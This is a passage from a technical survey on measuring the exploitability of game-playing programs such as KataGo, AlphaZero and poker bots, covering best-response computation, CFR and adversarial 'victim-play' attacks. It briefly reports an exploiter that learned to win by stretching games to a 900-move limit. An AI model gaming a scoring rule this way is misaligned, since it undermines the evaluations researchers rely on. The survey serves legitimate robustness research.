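### The spinning-top argument

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) offers a serious argument that weaknesses of this kind should fade as programs get stronger. It proposes that the strategies in games people enjoy form the shape of a spinning top. Height represents overall strength, and the width at each height represents non-transitivity, meaning how many strategies of about that strength beat one another in circles. The shape is narrow at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything, wide in the middle, where many styles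 counter one another, and narrow again towards perfect play.

If this is right, a program that has climbed past the middle has few cycles left to get caught in, so beating its predecessor is real progress. In a game with no cycles at all, simple self-play is enough to reach the best strategy. For a program in the wide part, Czarnecki and colleagues recommend training against a varied population. They prove that if the population contains a complete set of the styles at one level, any new program that beats every member belongs to a higher level.

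*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* also proves that the middle of Go's skill range contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In the proof, each strategy has an identifying number. The players begin by placing stones on separate halves of the board, and the order of the stones encodes their numbers. Each player then looks up the two numbers in a table that sets the winner, and the designated loser gives the game away. The table can contain any pattern of results, including a cycle of that length. These strategies play Go terribly, but they do not aim to lose every game, so they belong in the middle.

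Czarnecki and colleagues' evidence that the shape narrows towards the top comes from measurements of nine games, not from the proof. Eight were small: tic-tac-toe and a variant in which making a line loses, Connect Four, and Go, Hex and Quoridor on boards of three by three or four by four. For each of these, they built about 1,000 agents from standard tree-search programs, using different search depths and varying the random choices to get many versions at each depth. Some of the agents tried to lose. The ninth was the video game StarCraft II, for which they used results among the 900 agents from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar.

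To measure the width, they computed the equilibrium mixture for the whole table of results and set aside the agents in it as the first cluster. They then repeated this with the remaining agents until none were left. A large cluster means many agents are needed to cover one another's weaknesses at that level. In all nine games, the clusters were largest at the middle levels and small at the top and bottom.

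In two other games the clusters did not shrink with strength. In Blotto, where players divide a fixed number of units among several fields, the clusters keep growing as play improves, because a good player must mix over more arrangements. Kuhn poker, a toy version of poker with three cards, seems to behave the same way. So the argument's own evidence does not support applying it to poker.

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) objected that all the agents in the original study were artificial. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, they analysed over a billion human games from two online chess servers and found the same shape, with the most non-transitivity at ratings between about 1300 and 1700, where most players are. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar pattern among human players of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. These results make it more plausible that the shape holds for players who are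 trying to play well.

These measurements cover only the players in the sample. Tic-tac-toe has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ behaviorally distinct strategies, so 1,000 agents are a tiny selection, and how they were selected matters more than how many there are. Finding an exploiter takes a search for whatever beats one particular victim. Varying the depth and random choices of a general-purpose search program is very unlikely to produce one, and people who play for rating points have little reason to become one. A narrow top in such a sample shows that strong players of the usual kinds rarely form cycles in which each beats the next.

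The StarCraft sample did contain exploiters, which are agents trained to find weaknesses in the other agents. Czarnecki and colleagues report that the cycles began to emerge as these exploiters joined the population. They also warn that the sample is heavily skewed and reflects AlphaStar's training more than StarCraft itself.

Wang and colleagues consider their KataGo result evidence against the spinning top hypothesis, at least when it is used as a reason to trust strong programs. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the exploiter, and the exploiter beats KataGo. In the strictest version of the hypothesis, every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so a cycle can exist only within a single layer. KataGo and an amateur would then have to share a layer, and the top would not be narrow, as the hypothesis says it is.

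Czarnecki and colleagues do not claim that real games have such strict layers, and their clusters allow individual upsets. But clusters computed from these three players alone give a similar result. The equilibrium includes all three, so the amateur ends up in the top cluster beside KataGo. Cycles may still shrink with skill among most strong players, but that does not bound how much an opponent from outside the sample could win.

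*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* acknowledges that a learning algorithm trained only to beat certain opponents may arrive at a very weak strategy that happens to beat them. Czarnecki and colleagues conclude that cycles can affect algorithms much more than they affect human players.

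## Why beating one fixed opponent is easier than being safe against all

A safe policy has to hold up against every possible opponent, but an exploiter only has to beat one policy that never changes. Fixing the opponent turns the two-player game into a single-player problem, which usually takes much less computation to solve.

### Freezing the victim

Once a Go program has stopped learning, someone trying to beat it faces fixed odds. After each of that person's moves, the program's reply produces a new board. The reply may be random, but its probabilities depend only on the current board and don't change in response to the person's plans.

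When the opponent is fixed, the exploiter faces a Markov decision process, the standard model of one decision-maker acting under uncertainty. It has states, a set of moves in each state, the probabilities of the next state after each move, and a reward. In Go, the states are the boards on which the exploiter is to move, and the reward is the result of the game. Timbers and colleagues base their method of estimating exploitability on this reduction.

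The exploiter's best possible score from a state *s* follows from the states that come after it:

V(s) = the largest value, over all moves m, of Σ P(s′ | s, m) × V(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, m) is the probability that the victim's reply to move m leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all s′. When the game is over, V is the result. Working backwards from the finished games gives V for every state, and V at the start is the best response's score. The victim's policy determines this score, so the exploiter has a fixed target.

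As in the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, the exploiter never needs to randomise, because mixing moves can't do better than always playing a move with the highest value.

Even when cards are hidden, an exploiter who knows the victim's policy can work out how likely each hidden hand is, given the bets so far. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and the victim bets another 100 in the last round. The exploiter's hand beats every bluff and loses to every other hand the victim would bet. If 40% of the victim's bets in this situation are bluffs, calling earns 0.4 × 200 − 0.6 × 100 = 20 chips on average and folding earns nothing, so the exploiter should always call.

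A player who wants to be safe cannot treat the 40% as fixed. If it always calls, its opponent can stop bluffing, and each call then loses 100 chips. If it always folds, the opponent can bluff with every bad hand. A bluff risks 100 chips to win 100, so it breaks even when the player calls half the time, which is the safe rate. Likewise, a safe bluffer makes a third of its bets bluffs, so that calling earns 1/3 × 200 − 2/3 × 100 = 0. Each player's safe frequency depends on the other player's payoffs, so the two have to be worked out together.

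### Picking a row and solving a table

The same contrast appears in a payoff table, where each row is a policy for one player and each column is a policy for the other. The table below gives the row player's points in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win with rock is worth 2 points instead of 1.

| | Opponent plays rock | Opponent plays paper | Opponent plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 2 |
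| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −2 | 1 | 0 |

Against a victim who plays each move a third of the time, the rows of the payoff table average +1/3, 0 and −1/3. The exploiter can go through the table once and pick rock, which has the highest average.

Finding the safe policy means choosing probabilities *r*, *p* and *s* for rock, paper and scissors so that the worst column is as good as possible. This is a linear programme, which maximises one quantity subject to a set of linear constraints:

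maximise v, subject to

- p − 2s ≥ v (the opponent plays rock)
- s − r ≥ v (the opponent plays paper)
- 2r − p ≥ v (the opponent plays scissors)
- r + p + s = 1, with none of them negative

The solution is to play rock a quarter of the time, paper half the time and scissors a quarter of the time, with v = 0. Although rock pays the most, the safe player plays paper most often because this keeps an opponent from profiting with rock. The constraints must all hold at once, so a change that helps against one reply can hurt against another.

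For real games, the table is too large to write out. Leduc poker, a toy game with six cards, has only 288 situations in which a player must act, but *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) puts its number of deterministic policies at over 10⁸⁶. A more compact linear programme describes a policy by the sequences of moves it makes, but the memory that efficient solvers need for it still grows with the square of the number of situations.

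Counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, needs memory proportional only to the number of situations. It lets two policies play each other over many rounds. After each round, it computes a regret for every move, which is how much more that move would have earned than the policy the player used. In the next round, each player chooses among the moves with positive total regret, with probabilities proportional to those totals.

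In the table above, suppose both players start by playing each move a third of the time. Rock would have earned 1/3 of a point more, so both switch to rock. In that second round, paper would have earned a full point more. The totals are now 1/3 for rock and 1 for paper, and the players choose rock and paper in proportion to these totals, so in the third round they play rock a quarter of the time and paper three-quarters. In the next three rounds they play only paper. None of these policies is safe, but their average becomes safer. A best response wins 0.33 points a game against the starting policy and 0.21 against the average of the first six rounds. As the rounds continue, the average approaches the safe mixture.

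In a game with many moves, CFR keeps a separate regret for every move in every situation. It weights each regret by how likely the deal and the opponent's play are to lead to that situation if the player tries to reach it, hence the name "counterfactual". Together, these regrets put an upper limit on how much any complete policy could have gained, so in Leduc poker a few hundred running totals are enough to limit the regret for all 10⁸⁶ policies.

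In each round, CFR computes how well every move does against the opponent's current policy. An exploiter needs this kind of calculation only once because the victim's policy stays the same, while an equilibrium solver has to repeat it whenever the opponent's policy changes.

### Proving a weakness and proving safety

Consider a game without chance or hidden information in which each player takes ten turns, with ten legal moves at every turn. The victim is deterministic, so it always makes the same move in the same position. A single winning sequence of ten opponent moves proves that the victim can be beaten, and anyone can check it by replaying the game. Proving that the victim can't be beaten requires checking all 10¹⁰ sequences of opponent moves, which takes almost four months at a thousand sequences a second.

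The game has 10²⁰ possible lines. Checking a given policy requires examining only 10¹⁰ of them, because the policy fixes half the moves. Finding an unbeatable policy can require examining many more. A standard tree search would solve the game after about 2 × 10¹⁰ lines if it always tried the best move first, but with a bad move order it might examine nearly all 10²⁰.

If the victim randomises, a single win could be luck, so proving a weakness takes many games. Over 1,000 games, the standard error of a win rate is at most 1.6 percentage points, so a win rate like the 97.3% against KataGo is far too high to be luck. Match results cannot prove that the victim is safe, because the next opponent may know a winning line.

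Proving that a policy is safe takes the same effort as proving that it can be beaten only if someone can compute an exact best response to it. The policy is safe if that response gains nothing, and otherwise the response shows how to beat it.

### What complexity theory adds

Algorithms can solve a Markov decision process in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For some two-player games, nobody knows an algorithm this fast.

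The classic example is the simple stochastic game, which Anne Condon studied in 1992. A token moves along the arrows of a network, with no limit on the number of moves. At each point, one of the two players or a coin flip decides where it goes next, and the first player wins if it reaches a certain point. If one player's choices are fixed, the other player's best response can be computed in polynomial time. If neither player's choices are fixed, the best known algorithms for solving the game were for a long time subexponential, meaning faster than exponential but slower than any polynomial. In July 2026, *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm for 2-player turn-based games* was still refining bounds of this kind.

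That autumn an unreleased OpenAI model produced a stronger result. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), in a list from October, includes quasipolynomial algorithms for stochastic games and two related families. Their running time grows roughly like the size of the problem raised to a power that slowly increases with the size. This is a large improvement but still not polynomial. As of October 2026, the gap between the one-player and two-player problems had therefore narrowed since 1992 but not closed.

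Mean-payoff games are a related family. They also have a token on a network, but no coin flips. Each arrow has a numerical weight, and one player wants a low average weight over an endless game while the other wants a high one. If one player's choice at each point is fixed, the other only has to find the loop with the best average weight, which takes polynomial time. Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, prove that even if one player's optimal strategy is already known, finding an optimal strategy for the other is, up to polynomial factors, as hard as solving the game from scratch.

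The known strategy doesn't help because a best response to a perfect player need not be safe. Dorfman and Zwick give an example with two points, *a* and *b*. At *a*, the player who wants low costs can stay or move to *b*. At *b*, the player who wants high costs can stay or move to *a*. Staying costs nothing, while going back and forth has a negative average cost. If the low-cost player always stays at *a*, moving there from *b* is a best response for the high-cost player, since the average cost is zero either way. But if the low-cost player moves back to *b* each time, the average cost is negative, so the high-cost player's only safe choice at *b* is to stay.

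In rock-paper-scissors, every policy breaks even against an opponent who picks each move at random with equal probability, so every policy, even always playing rock, is a best response to that opponent. A program that learned to break even against this perfect player could still be as exploitable as possible.

*The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) studies how much fast best responses help an equilibrium solver. In a game where each player has *N* policies, a solver that can only look up payoffs, one entry per step, needs about *N* steps to approximate the game value. If the solver can also get the best response to any mixture of policies in one step, it needs about √*N* steps, and Hazan and Koren prove that in general no algorithm can do much better. An exploiter with the same ability needs only one step to find the best response to a fixed opponent.

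*Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (2022) proves nearly the same lower limit for tables that contain only wins and losses. This limit holds even if the solver only has to estimate the value to within 0.25, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

For a table with 10⁸⁶ rows, √*N* is 10⁴³, far more than any computer could handle. But computers solve Leduc poker easily, because these limits apply to tables with no structure an algorithm could use. Poker policies are built from separate decisions, and two policies that differ in only one situation earn almost the same. CFR relies on this structure.

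Hazan and Koren make a second comparison, closer to the difference between an exploiter and a safe player. A learner who faces a fixed but unknown distribution of opponent moves can find a nearly best policy from a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of *N*, which is about 200 for 10⁸⁶ policies. When an adversary chooses the moves, the time needed grows with √*N*, even though the learner can find the best policy in hindsight in one step.

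These results do not rule out finding an equilibrium in the games that people play. In a game of limited length, working backwards (if nothing is hidden) or solving the compact linear programme (if cards are hidden) finds an equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. For such games, the practical question is how many times more computation it takes to find an equilibrium than a best response.

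### The price in limit hold'em

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, is one of the few large games where researchers have done the computation both for beating one fixed opponent and for being safe against all opponents.

*Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, by Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, describes how to compute an exact best response to a given policy. The basic method walks through the whole game once. On the way down, it records how likely the victim is to reach each point with each possible hand. Where play ends, it weights the payoffs by these probabilities. On the way back up, it adds the branch values where the victim or the deal decides, and takes the highest value where the exploiter decides. Limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states, so this walk would take about ten years even at three billion states per second.

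Johanson and colleagues sped up the calculation by walking through only what both players can see, the bets and the shared cards. At each point, up to 1,326 possible exploiter hands share one set of victim probabilities, which they estimate made the walk about 110 times faster. Treating equivalent suits as one made the tree 21.5 times smaller, and a faster way of comparing hands at the end of the game sped up that step 7.7 times. The full calculation for both seats took 76 CPU-days, or just over a day on 72 processors.

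To solve the game itself, Bowling and colleagues used a variant of CFR called CFR+. CFR+ never lets a total regret fall below zero, so it returns to a move that did badly early on as soon as that move becomes useful. The program ran for 68.5 days on 200 computers with 24 cores each. The final policy has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g, less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand.

| | Best response to one policy | Essentially solving the game |
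|---|---|---|
| Method | one walk through the game | 1,579 rounds of CFR+ |
| Computation | 76 CPU-days | 900 core-years |
| Elapsed time | just over a day on 72 processors | 68.5 days on 4,800 cores |

By these figures, solving the game took about 4,300 times as much computation as finding the best response to one policy. The ratio is rough because the two projects used different hardware and the 900 core-years include work on an average policy that Bowling and colleagues later discarded.

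A round of CFR+ took about 210 core-days, less than three times as much as a best response, so the gap in computation comes almost entirely from running 1,579 rounds. The gap also depends on how safe the policy has to be, since stopping earlier would have used less computation but left the policy more exploitable.

An exploiter that only needs to win can fall well short of the exact best response. The 76 CPU-days go toward finding the largest possible win against the victim, but a policy that wins 60% of its games is enough to show a weakness. A safe policy can't fall short in the same way, because a single remaining weakness can be enough for an opponent to win.

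### What access the exploiter needs

The 76 CPU-day computation requires complete knowledge of the victim. Johanson and colleagues looked up the probability of every move in every situation, in some cases with help from the programs' developers. They think an opponent without this knowledge would be unlikely to win as much. The method also needs a victim that responds quickly. Bowling and colleagues could not compute the exploitability of PsOpti4, a poker program from 2003, because it takes too long to act.

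For chess and Go, Timbers and colleagues assume less access to the victim, but still more than an ordinary opponent has. Their exploiter uses the victim's network during its search to predict replies to the moves it is considering, so it doesn't need a list of the victim's moves in every position.

The least demanding assumption is that the exploiter can only play games against the victim and see the results. It then has to learn the victim's replies by trial and error, which takes games as well as computation.

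In all three cases, the victim must stay the same while the exploiter learns. If a developer retrains the victim, the exploiter may have to start again. A victim that adapts to its opponent during play also isn't fixed in the simple sense, because its replies depend on more than the current position.

Keeping a program secret can raise the cost to exploit it, but its exploitability stays the same.

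### When a fixed opponent is not easier

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020) studies how much data learning requires, and its results are a useful check on the claim that exploiting one fixed opponent is easier than being safe against all. It covers games small enough to store in a table, with *S* states, *A* moves for one player and *B* for the other. Both players see the state and know each other's past moves, but they have to learn the rules by playing.

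A learner needs about *SA* games to find the best policy in a single-player problem with *S* states and *A* moves, ignoring the length of the game and the accuracy required. When a second player has *B* moves, earlier methods needed about *S*²*AB* games to find an equilibrium. Bai and colleagues present a self-play method that needs about *S*(*A* + *B*), which is the theoretical minimum except for a factor that depends on the length of the game. If both players have 100 moves, *A* + *B* is 200 and *AB* is 10,000. Finding an equilibrium with this method then takes about twice as many games as solving the single-player problem, apart from the length factor.

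The method needs so little data because each player learns only the value of its own moves and never tries every pair of moves. Its guarantee applies to a complicated mixture of all the policies used during training, which must all be stored to play it. Like the averages in fictitious play and CFR, this mixture differs from the final checkpoint that a developer would normally release.

The result shows that learning to play safely need not take a lot of computation when a program can visit every state many times. This doesn't carry over to large games. Go has around 10¹⁷⁰ decision points, so no program can visit more than a tiny fraction of them. *S* can also be smaller for a program that only has to beat one fixed opponent. In the 20-turn game above, an exploiter can only reach positions that the victim's moves allow, which number at most about 10¹⁰, while the complete game can have up to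 10²⁰. A program that has to be safe against every opponent must also prepare for replies that this victim never makes.

Bai and colleagues also found a case in which exploiting one fixed opponent is harder than being safe against all. The reduction to a Markov decision process assumes that the fixed opponent's replies depend only on the current state. If they can also depend on the history of the game, the opponent can follow a pattern that is very hard to learn. For instance, its move might depend on whether it chose a certain option an odd or even number of times on a secret set of earlier turns, with occasional random exceptions.

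Finding such a secret set is called learning parity with noise, and some encryption schemes rely on its difficulty. Bai and colleagues construct a game with two states and two moves per player in which any efficient method for learning best responses would also solve this problem. Finding an equilibrium in the same game is easy because a safe player can ignore the history.

One can still treat this victim as part of a Markov decision process by using the whole history as the state. But if each player has two moves to choose from each turn, there are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible histories after 50 turns, which is too many to solve the single-player problem this way.

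Most game programs are much simpler targets. The networks that Timbers and colleagues attacked in chess and Go receive only the current board, or a few recent boards, so they cannot follow a secret rule about moves made long ago. A developer could make the exploiter's task harder by choosing one of several checkpoints at random before each game. The exploiter would then have to infer from the moves which checkpoint it was facing, so its best reply would again depend on earlier moves.

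Even a simple fixed victim can be hard to beat by trial and error. In self-play, a learner wins about half of its games at every stage, so it can learn which moves to favour by comparing wins with losses. An exploiter that loses every game gets the same result whatever it does. If only one of the 10¹⁰ lines in the 20-turn game beats the victim, playing at random for a million games gives an exploiter about a one in 10,000 chance of finding it. Timbers and colleagues suspect that this is why their exploiter could not beat the stronger chess checkpoints.

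An exploiter's failure to beat the victim doesn't show whether the victim is safe, because the exploiter loses both to a victim with no weakness and to one whose weakness it hasn't found.

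## How exploitability is estimated in games too large to solve

A complete walk through the game gives a policy's exact exploitability in limit hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points according to Timbers and colleagues. Heads-up no-limit hold'em, in which players can bet any number of chips, has about 10¹⁶⁰, and Go has even more. These games are too large for a complete walk, so researchers build an exploiter, have it play many games against the victim and measure how much it wins. Their methods differ in how much information about the victim they require and in how they evaluate positions that can't be searched to the end.

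### The exact walk

Johanson and colleagues made the walk through the game tree practical for limit hold'em by speeding up the comparison of hands. At the end of a hand, five shared cards are on the table, and each player holds one of 1,081 possible pairs from the other 47. Comparing every pair with every other would take over a million comparisons. If the program sorts the pairs by strength, one pass up the list is enough, because the exploiter's chance of winning with a pair is the total probability of the victim's weaker pairs. The two players can't hold the same card, so the program subtracts the probability of the victim's pairs that contain either of the exploiter's cards. It then adds back the probability of the pair that contains both, which it has subtracted twice.

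After the first betting round, the walk also splits into 24,570 separate pieces that take about 4.5 minutes each, so doubling the number of processors roughly halves the time.

Treating equivalent suits as one gives the correct exploitability only if the strategy being evaluated also treats them alike. Even with this and the other shortcuts, the calculation has to cover every betting sequence, which makes it infeasible for no-limit hold'em.

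### Local best response

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, replaced the complete walk with a look one move ahead. Their program, called local best response, plays ordinary hands against the victim. It needs to know how likely the victim is to make each move with each possible hand. At each of its turns, it does the following:

1. It updates the victim's range, which is the probability of each hand that the victim could hold. It multiplies each hand's probability by the chance that the victim would have made its last move with that hand, then rescales the total to one.
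2. It deals out every possible combination of the remaining shared cards to find how often its own hand beats this range.
3. For each bet on a fixed list, it looks up how often the victim would fold and computes what the bet earns on average if nobody bets again.

It then makes the most profitable move, or folds if every other move loses money.

Suppose half of the victim's possible hands are strong and half are weak, and it always bets the strong ones but only a quarter of the weak ones. After it bets, the chance that it holds a strong hand rises from 50% to 80%.

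For a bet of *b* chips, when there is no earlier bet to match, the calculation in step 3 is

value = f × pot + (1 − f) × [w × (pot + b) − (1 − w) × b]

where *f* is the chance that the victim folds and *w* is the exploiter's chance of winning if it doesn't. Say the pot is 100 chips and the exploiter's hand beats only 10% of the victim's range. Checking is then worth 10 chips. If the victim would fold 60% of its hands to a bet of 100, including all those that the exploiter beats, the bet earns 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 chips. Local best response therefore bluffs, and it wins money because the victim folds too often.

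The estimate is the average winnings over many hands. The method also works against programs that compute their strategy during play, as long as they respond within minutes. With 56 bet sizes on the list, a batch of 1,000 hands took up to eight hours. Lisý and Bowling ran 10 to 20 batches at a time on each 24-core machine.

Local best response tends to bet too early because it assumes that betting stops after its own move. Lisý and Bowling tested it on a player who always calls, with 200 big blinds at stake. The best response waits for the last card and bets everything if its hand is better than average. It bets half the time and wins three-quarters of those bets, which earns ½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds a hand. Local best response won 34. When Lisý and Bowling made it check and call through the first two betting rounds, it won 49.

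The estimate also depends heavily on which bets the method can make and in which rounds. Against Slumbot, a strong no-limit program, estimates ranged from 496 to 4,020 mbb/g.

*Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) describes a method that looks further ahead than local best response. It solves the next part of the game with the victim's policy held fixed, and beyond that part it uses a value function, a trained estimate of what each hand is worth if both players play an equilibrium from there on. Strong poker programs already have such a function, so the method needs no training for each new victim. But the estimates leave out the victim's later mistakes, so the exploiter undervalues lines that would lead to them. The method still won more than local best response in poker.

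### Learned best response

Games other than poker have no obvious rule of thumb like "nobody bets again" for estimating the value of a position. Timbers and colleagues therefore train a neural network to estimate that value against the specific agent being tested. Their method, ISMCTS-BR, combines this network with the kind of tree search that AlphaZero uses.

Unlike AlphaZero's search, this search starts each walk down the tree by drawing the victim's hidden cards from the exact range, as in local best response, and draws the victim's moves from the victim's policy. The network trains as it would in self-play, except that the opponent never changes.

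The method needs the victim's move probabilities and a range small enough to store. If the victim is too slow to query or only its moves are visible, the attacker can train a second network to imitate it and search against the imitation. A poor imitation makes the exploiter weaker, but the exploiter's average winnings against the real victim still give a lower bound on the victim's exploitability.

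Timbers and colleagues presented the method in 2020 and, in the 2022 published version, compared the exploiter's winnings with those of an exact best response in many games. Against a player who moves at random, the exploiter won 98% as much as an exact best response in Leduc poker and at least 95% as much in most other games. Against policies from ten rounds of the equilibrium solver CFR+, it won 95% to nearly 100% as much in Goofspiel, a bidding card game, and on small maps of the board game Scotland Yard.

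Timbers and colleagues also compared their exploiter with local best response in limit hold'em, where the exact values are known. In mbb/g, averaged over the two seats, the results were:

| Victim | Local best response | Learned best response | Exact best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 750 | 750 | 750 |
| Always calls | 1,155 | 1,135 | 1,165 |
| Moves at random | 2,845 | 3,980 | 4,400 |

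Local best response does slightly better than the learned exploiter against the player who always calls, because that player never bets, as the method assumes. Against a player who moves at random, local best response finds only 65% of the possible winnings, while the learned exploiter finds 90%.

These checks are encouraging, but they cover only small games or simple opponents. In chess, even against a player that moves at random, the learned exploiter reached only 90% of the maximum score, equivalent to drawing one game in ten and winning the rest.

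### The attacks on AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues also attacked two versions of AlphaZero in Go. One learned to predict the winner from the final result of each game, the other from an estimate made 25 steps later. Both searched 800 positions per move. Each training run of the exploiter used about 128 Google TPU v4 chips to play the games.

| | 25-step version | Final-result version |
|---|---|---|
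| Score against the other version | 76.75% | 23.25% |
| Learned exploiter's score against it | about 40% | about 20% |
| Exploitability that these games prove | none | at least 0.27 |

Timbers and colleagues conclude that the final-result version is the weaker player but is less exploitable. If that is right, a developer who chose between the two versions by head-to-head results would pick the more exploitable one.

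But the exploiter lost most of its games against both versions, and a score below 50% doesn't establish any exploitability. The best exploiter of the final-result version in this experiment was the other version, which beat it 76.75% of the time. So these games don't show which version is less exploitable.

The exploiter did much better when trained with a curriculum, a schedule of increasingly difficult opponents. It trained against AlphaZero at one visit per move, then at 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. The published text gives the resulting win rate as around 90%. Wang and colleagues, citing the graph of this experiment, give 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. By either account, the exploiter now won most of its games, although only its own training had changed.

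### Victim-play

Wang and colleagues developed a similar method, which they call victim-play, at about the same time and used it against KataGo. The exploiter plays against a frozen copy of the victim and learns only from positions where it is the exploiter's turn, because learning from the victim's moves would teach it to imitate the victim.

Like Timbers and colleagues' exploiter, this one uses the victim's network to predict the victim's moves during its search. The attacker must therefore be able to run that network on any position, but does not need to see its weights.

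This prediction takes little computation, but it is imperfect because the real victim also searches before it moves. A more accurate variant runs the victim's whole search for every predicted move. For a victim that uses 4,096 visits per move, this takes about 4,096 times as much computation. The more accurate variant worked better for an early exploiter, but it gave the final one no advantage against victims with up to 128 visits, the highest number tested in that comparison.

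The exploiter starts with a random network and loses nearly every game. It can still learn from these losses because KataGo's training method has the network predict other things besides the winner, such as which player will own each point at the end. The exploiter also trains on a curriculum of increasingly strong opponents, from early checkpoints to late ones and then from little search to a lot. Tseng and colleagues, who used the same method, usually moved to the next stage when the exploiter won 75% of its games. In one run they moved from 128 to 256 visits too early, and the exploiter stopped improving until they went back to 128.

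An exploiter may also find flaws in the training set-up instead of the victim. Tseng and colleagues found that one of their exploiters learned to prolong games to a 900-move limit, when the software scored the unfinished board. They worried that it could win this way from positions it would lose if play continued. Counting these games as losses reduced the share of games that reached the limit from 59% to 22%, and a penalty larger than any normal loss reduced it to zero.

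Wang and colleagues' first exploiter won by getting KataGo to end the game too early, so they prevented KataGo from doing this and trained a second exploiter.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* required more of an exploiter than a high win rate, because a stronger Go program would also beat KataGo without showing that KataGo has a particular weakness. The paper therefore looked for an exploiter that beats KataGo but loses to players KataGo beats. It also tracked the exploiter's training and search, since a copy of KataGo with more training or more time per move could beat the original.

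### Exploiters without search

The simplest exploiter uses plain reinforcement learning. It plays against the frozen victim and shifts its policy towards the moves that led to wins. It needs neither the victim's network nor a way to try out moves in advance, so it can be used in video games and robot simulations, where tree search is often impractical.

Victim-play builds on an attack of this kind that Adam Gleave and others published in 2020. Their victims were simulated humanoid robots that had learned by self-play to compete against each other. According to Wang and colleagues, an exploiter in such simulations can often win just by causing small changes in the victim's actions. These victims played below human level, as Tseng and colleagues point out, so the attack did not show whether more capable programs would have similar weaknesses.

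Without search, the exploiter cannot look ahead to avoid bad moves, and it learns mainly from the outcomes of games. It therefore works best when the victim's mistakes are frequent enough to find by chance, or when the game gives rewards before it ends.

### Why every estimate is a lower bound

All of these exploiters make legal moves against the real victim, so on average they can't win more than the best response would. An exploiter that wrongly predicts the victim's next move wins fewer points, which can't make the estimate too high. Only luck can do that, and playing more games reduces its effect. Lisý and Bowling played 50,000 hands twice, with the seats swapped, and the margin of error in their main tests was still around 100 mbb/g.

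But the estimate can be far too low. One of the poker programs that Lisý and Bowling tested used only a few bet sizes. With both exploiters restricted to those sizes, an exact best response won 90 mbb/g, but local best response lost 536, which alone would have made the program look unbeatable. When local best response could use other bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403 mbb/g.

Better attack methods keep raising exploitability estimates. Timbers and colleagues' exploiter won 1,259 mbb/g against Slumbot, and Milec and colleagues report winning significantly more, although Slumbot's policy had not become worse. Similarly, when two victims are compared, a lower estimate for one may only mean that the attack on it went badly.

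Tseng and colleagues trained a version of KataGo and an exploiter in turn, for nine rounds. Three of the versions looked more robust than the others because the exploiters trained to beat them did relatively poorly. But the last exploiter beat all of the versions. Tseng and colleagues concluded that those earlier exploiters had got stuck during training and that the three versions were no more robust than the rest.

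A failed attack is therefore informative only if the report states how much computation the exploiter used in training, how many visits each side had, what access the exploiter had to the victim and whether it used a curriculum. It also helps to know that the same attack, with the same settings, has beaten a comparable victim, because otherwise the failure could come from a bug in the attack. Timbers and colleagues found tests against trivial poker players particularly helpful for ruling this out while developing their method.

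### Equally exploitable, but not equally easy to beat

Even the exact exploitability of a Go program would be nearly uninformative if the program always plays the same move in the same position, because it could take only two values. Go with 6.5 points of compensation has no draws, so a best response always wins with the colour that perfect play favours. With the other colour, it wins if the program makes a single decisive mistake anywhere along a line that the best response can force. Over both colours, the best response therefore wins either half its games, for an exploitability of 0, or all of them, for an exploitability of ½.

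In chess, if perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, the best response wins or draws with each colour, so exploitability can only be 0, ¼ or ½. An engine that loses to one subtle line can therefore get the worst value, ½, the same as an engine that always resigns.

Programs that randomise their moves can have intermediate exploitability, since a best response may not be able to force the losing line every time. But exploitability still doesn't measure how hard that line is to find.

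Poker has a finer scale because players win and lose varying numbers of chips, but the same problem can occur. In Leduc poker, a policy that always folds has an exploitability of 1, and the policy that CFR+ reaches after seven rounds has 1.01. Timbers and colleagues trained their exploiter against each and found the CFR+ policy harder to exploit. The final scores were similar, so the difference shows only in how the exploiter's winnings rise during training.

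### Measuring the cost to exploit

Tseng and colleagues use this idea to measure robustness in three ways: whether the victim makes blunders a human wouldn't, how much training an exploiter needs, and how much search the victim needs to defend itself.

The first, human robustness, compares the victim with a person of ordinary skill, a standard from patent law. A hypothetical observer who knows everything about the game can hand some of the victim's decisions to this person. If the person would then consistently and deliberately get a much better result, the victim isn't human-robust. The observer picks the moments because the person would otherwise have to guess when the victim is about to blunder. The person gets no hindsight and must have a reason for the move, so a lucky choice doesn't count.

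None of the Go programs that Tseng and colleagues tested met this standard, because an amateur could refute the attacks that beat them. The measure is harder to apply when people are unsure of the right move.

Training-compute robustness is the least computation needed to train an exploiter that wins a given share of its games while using no more computation per move than the victim. Nobody can try every way of training an exploiter, so a successful attack gives only an upper limit on this amount. A copy of the victim wins half its games against the victim, so reaching 50% never takes more computation than the victim's own training, and it takes none if the attacker has the victim's weights.

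Estimates can understate the victim's exploitability and overstate the effort needed to exploit it. Both errors make the victim look safer than it is.

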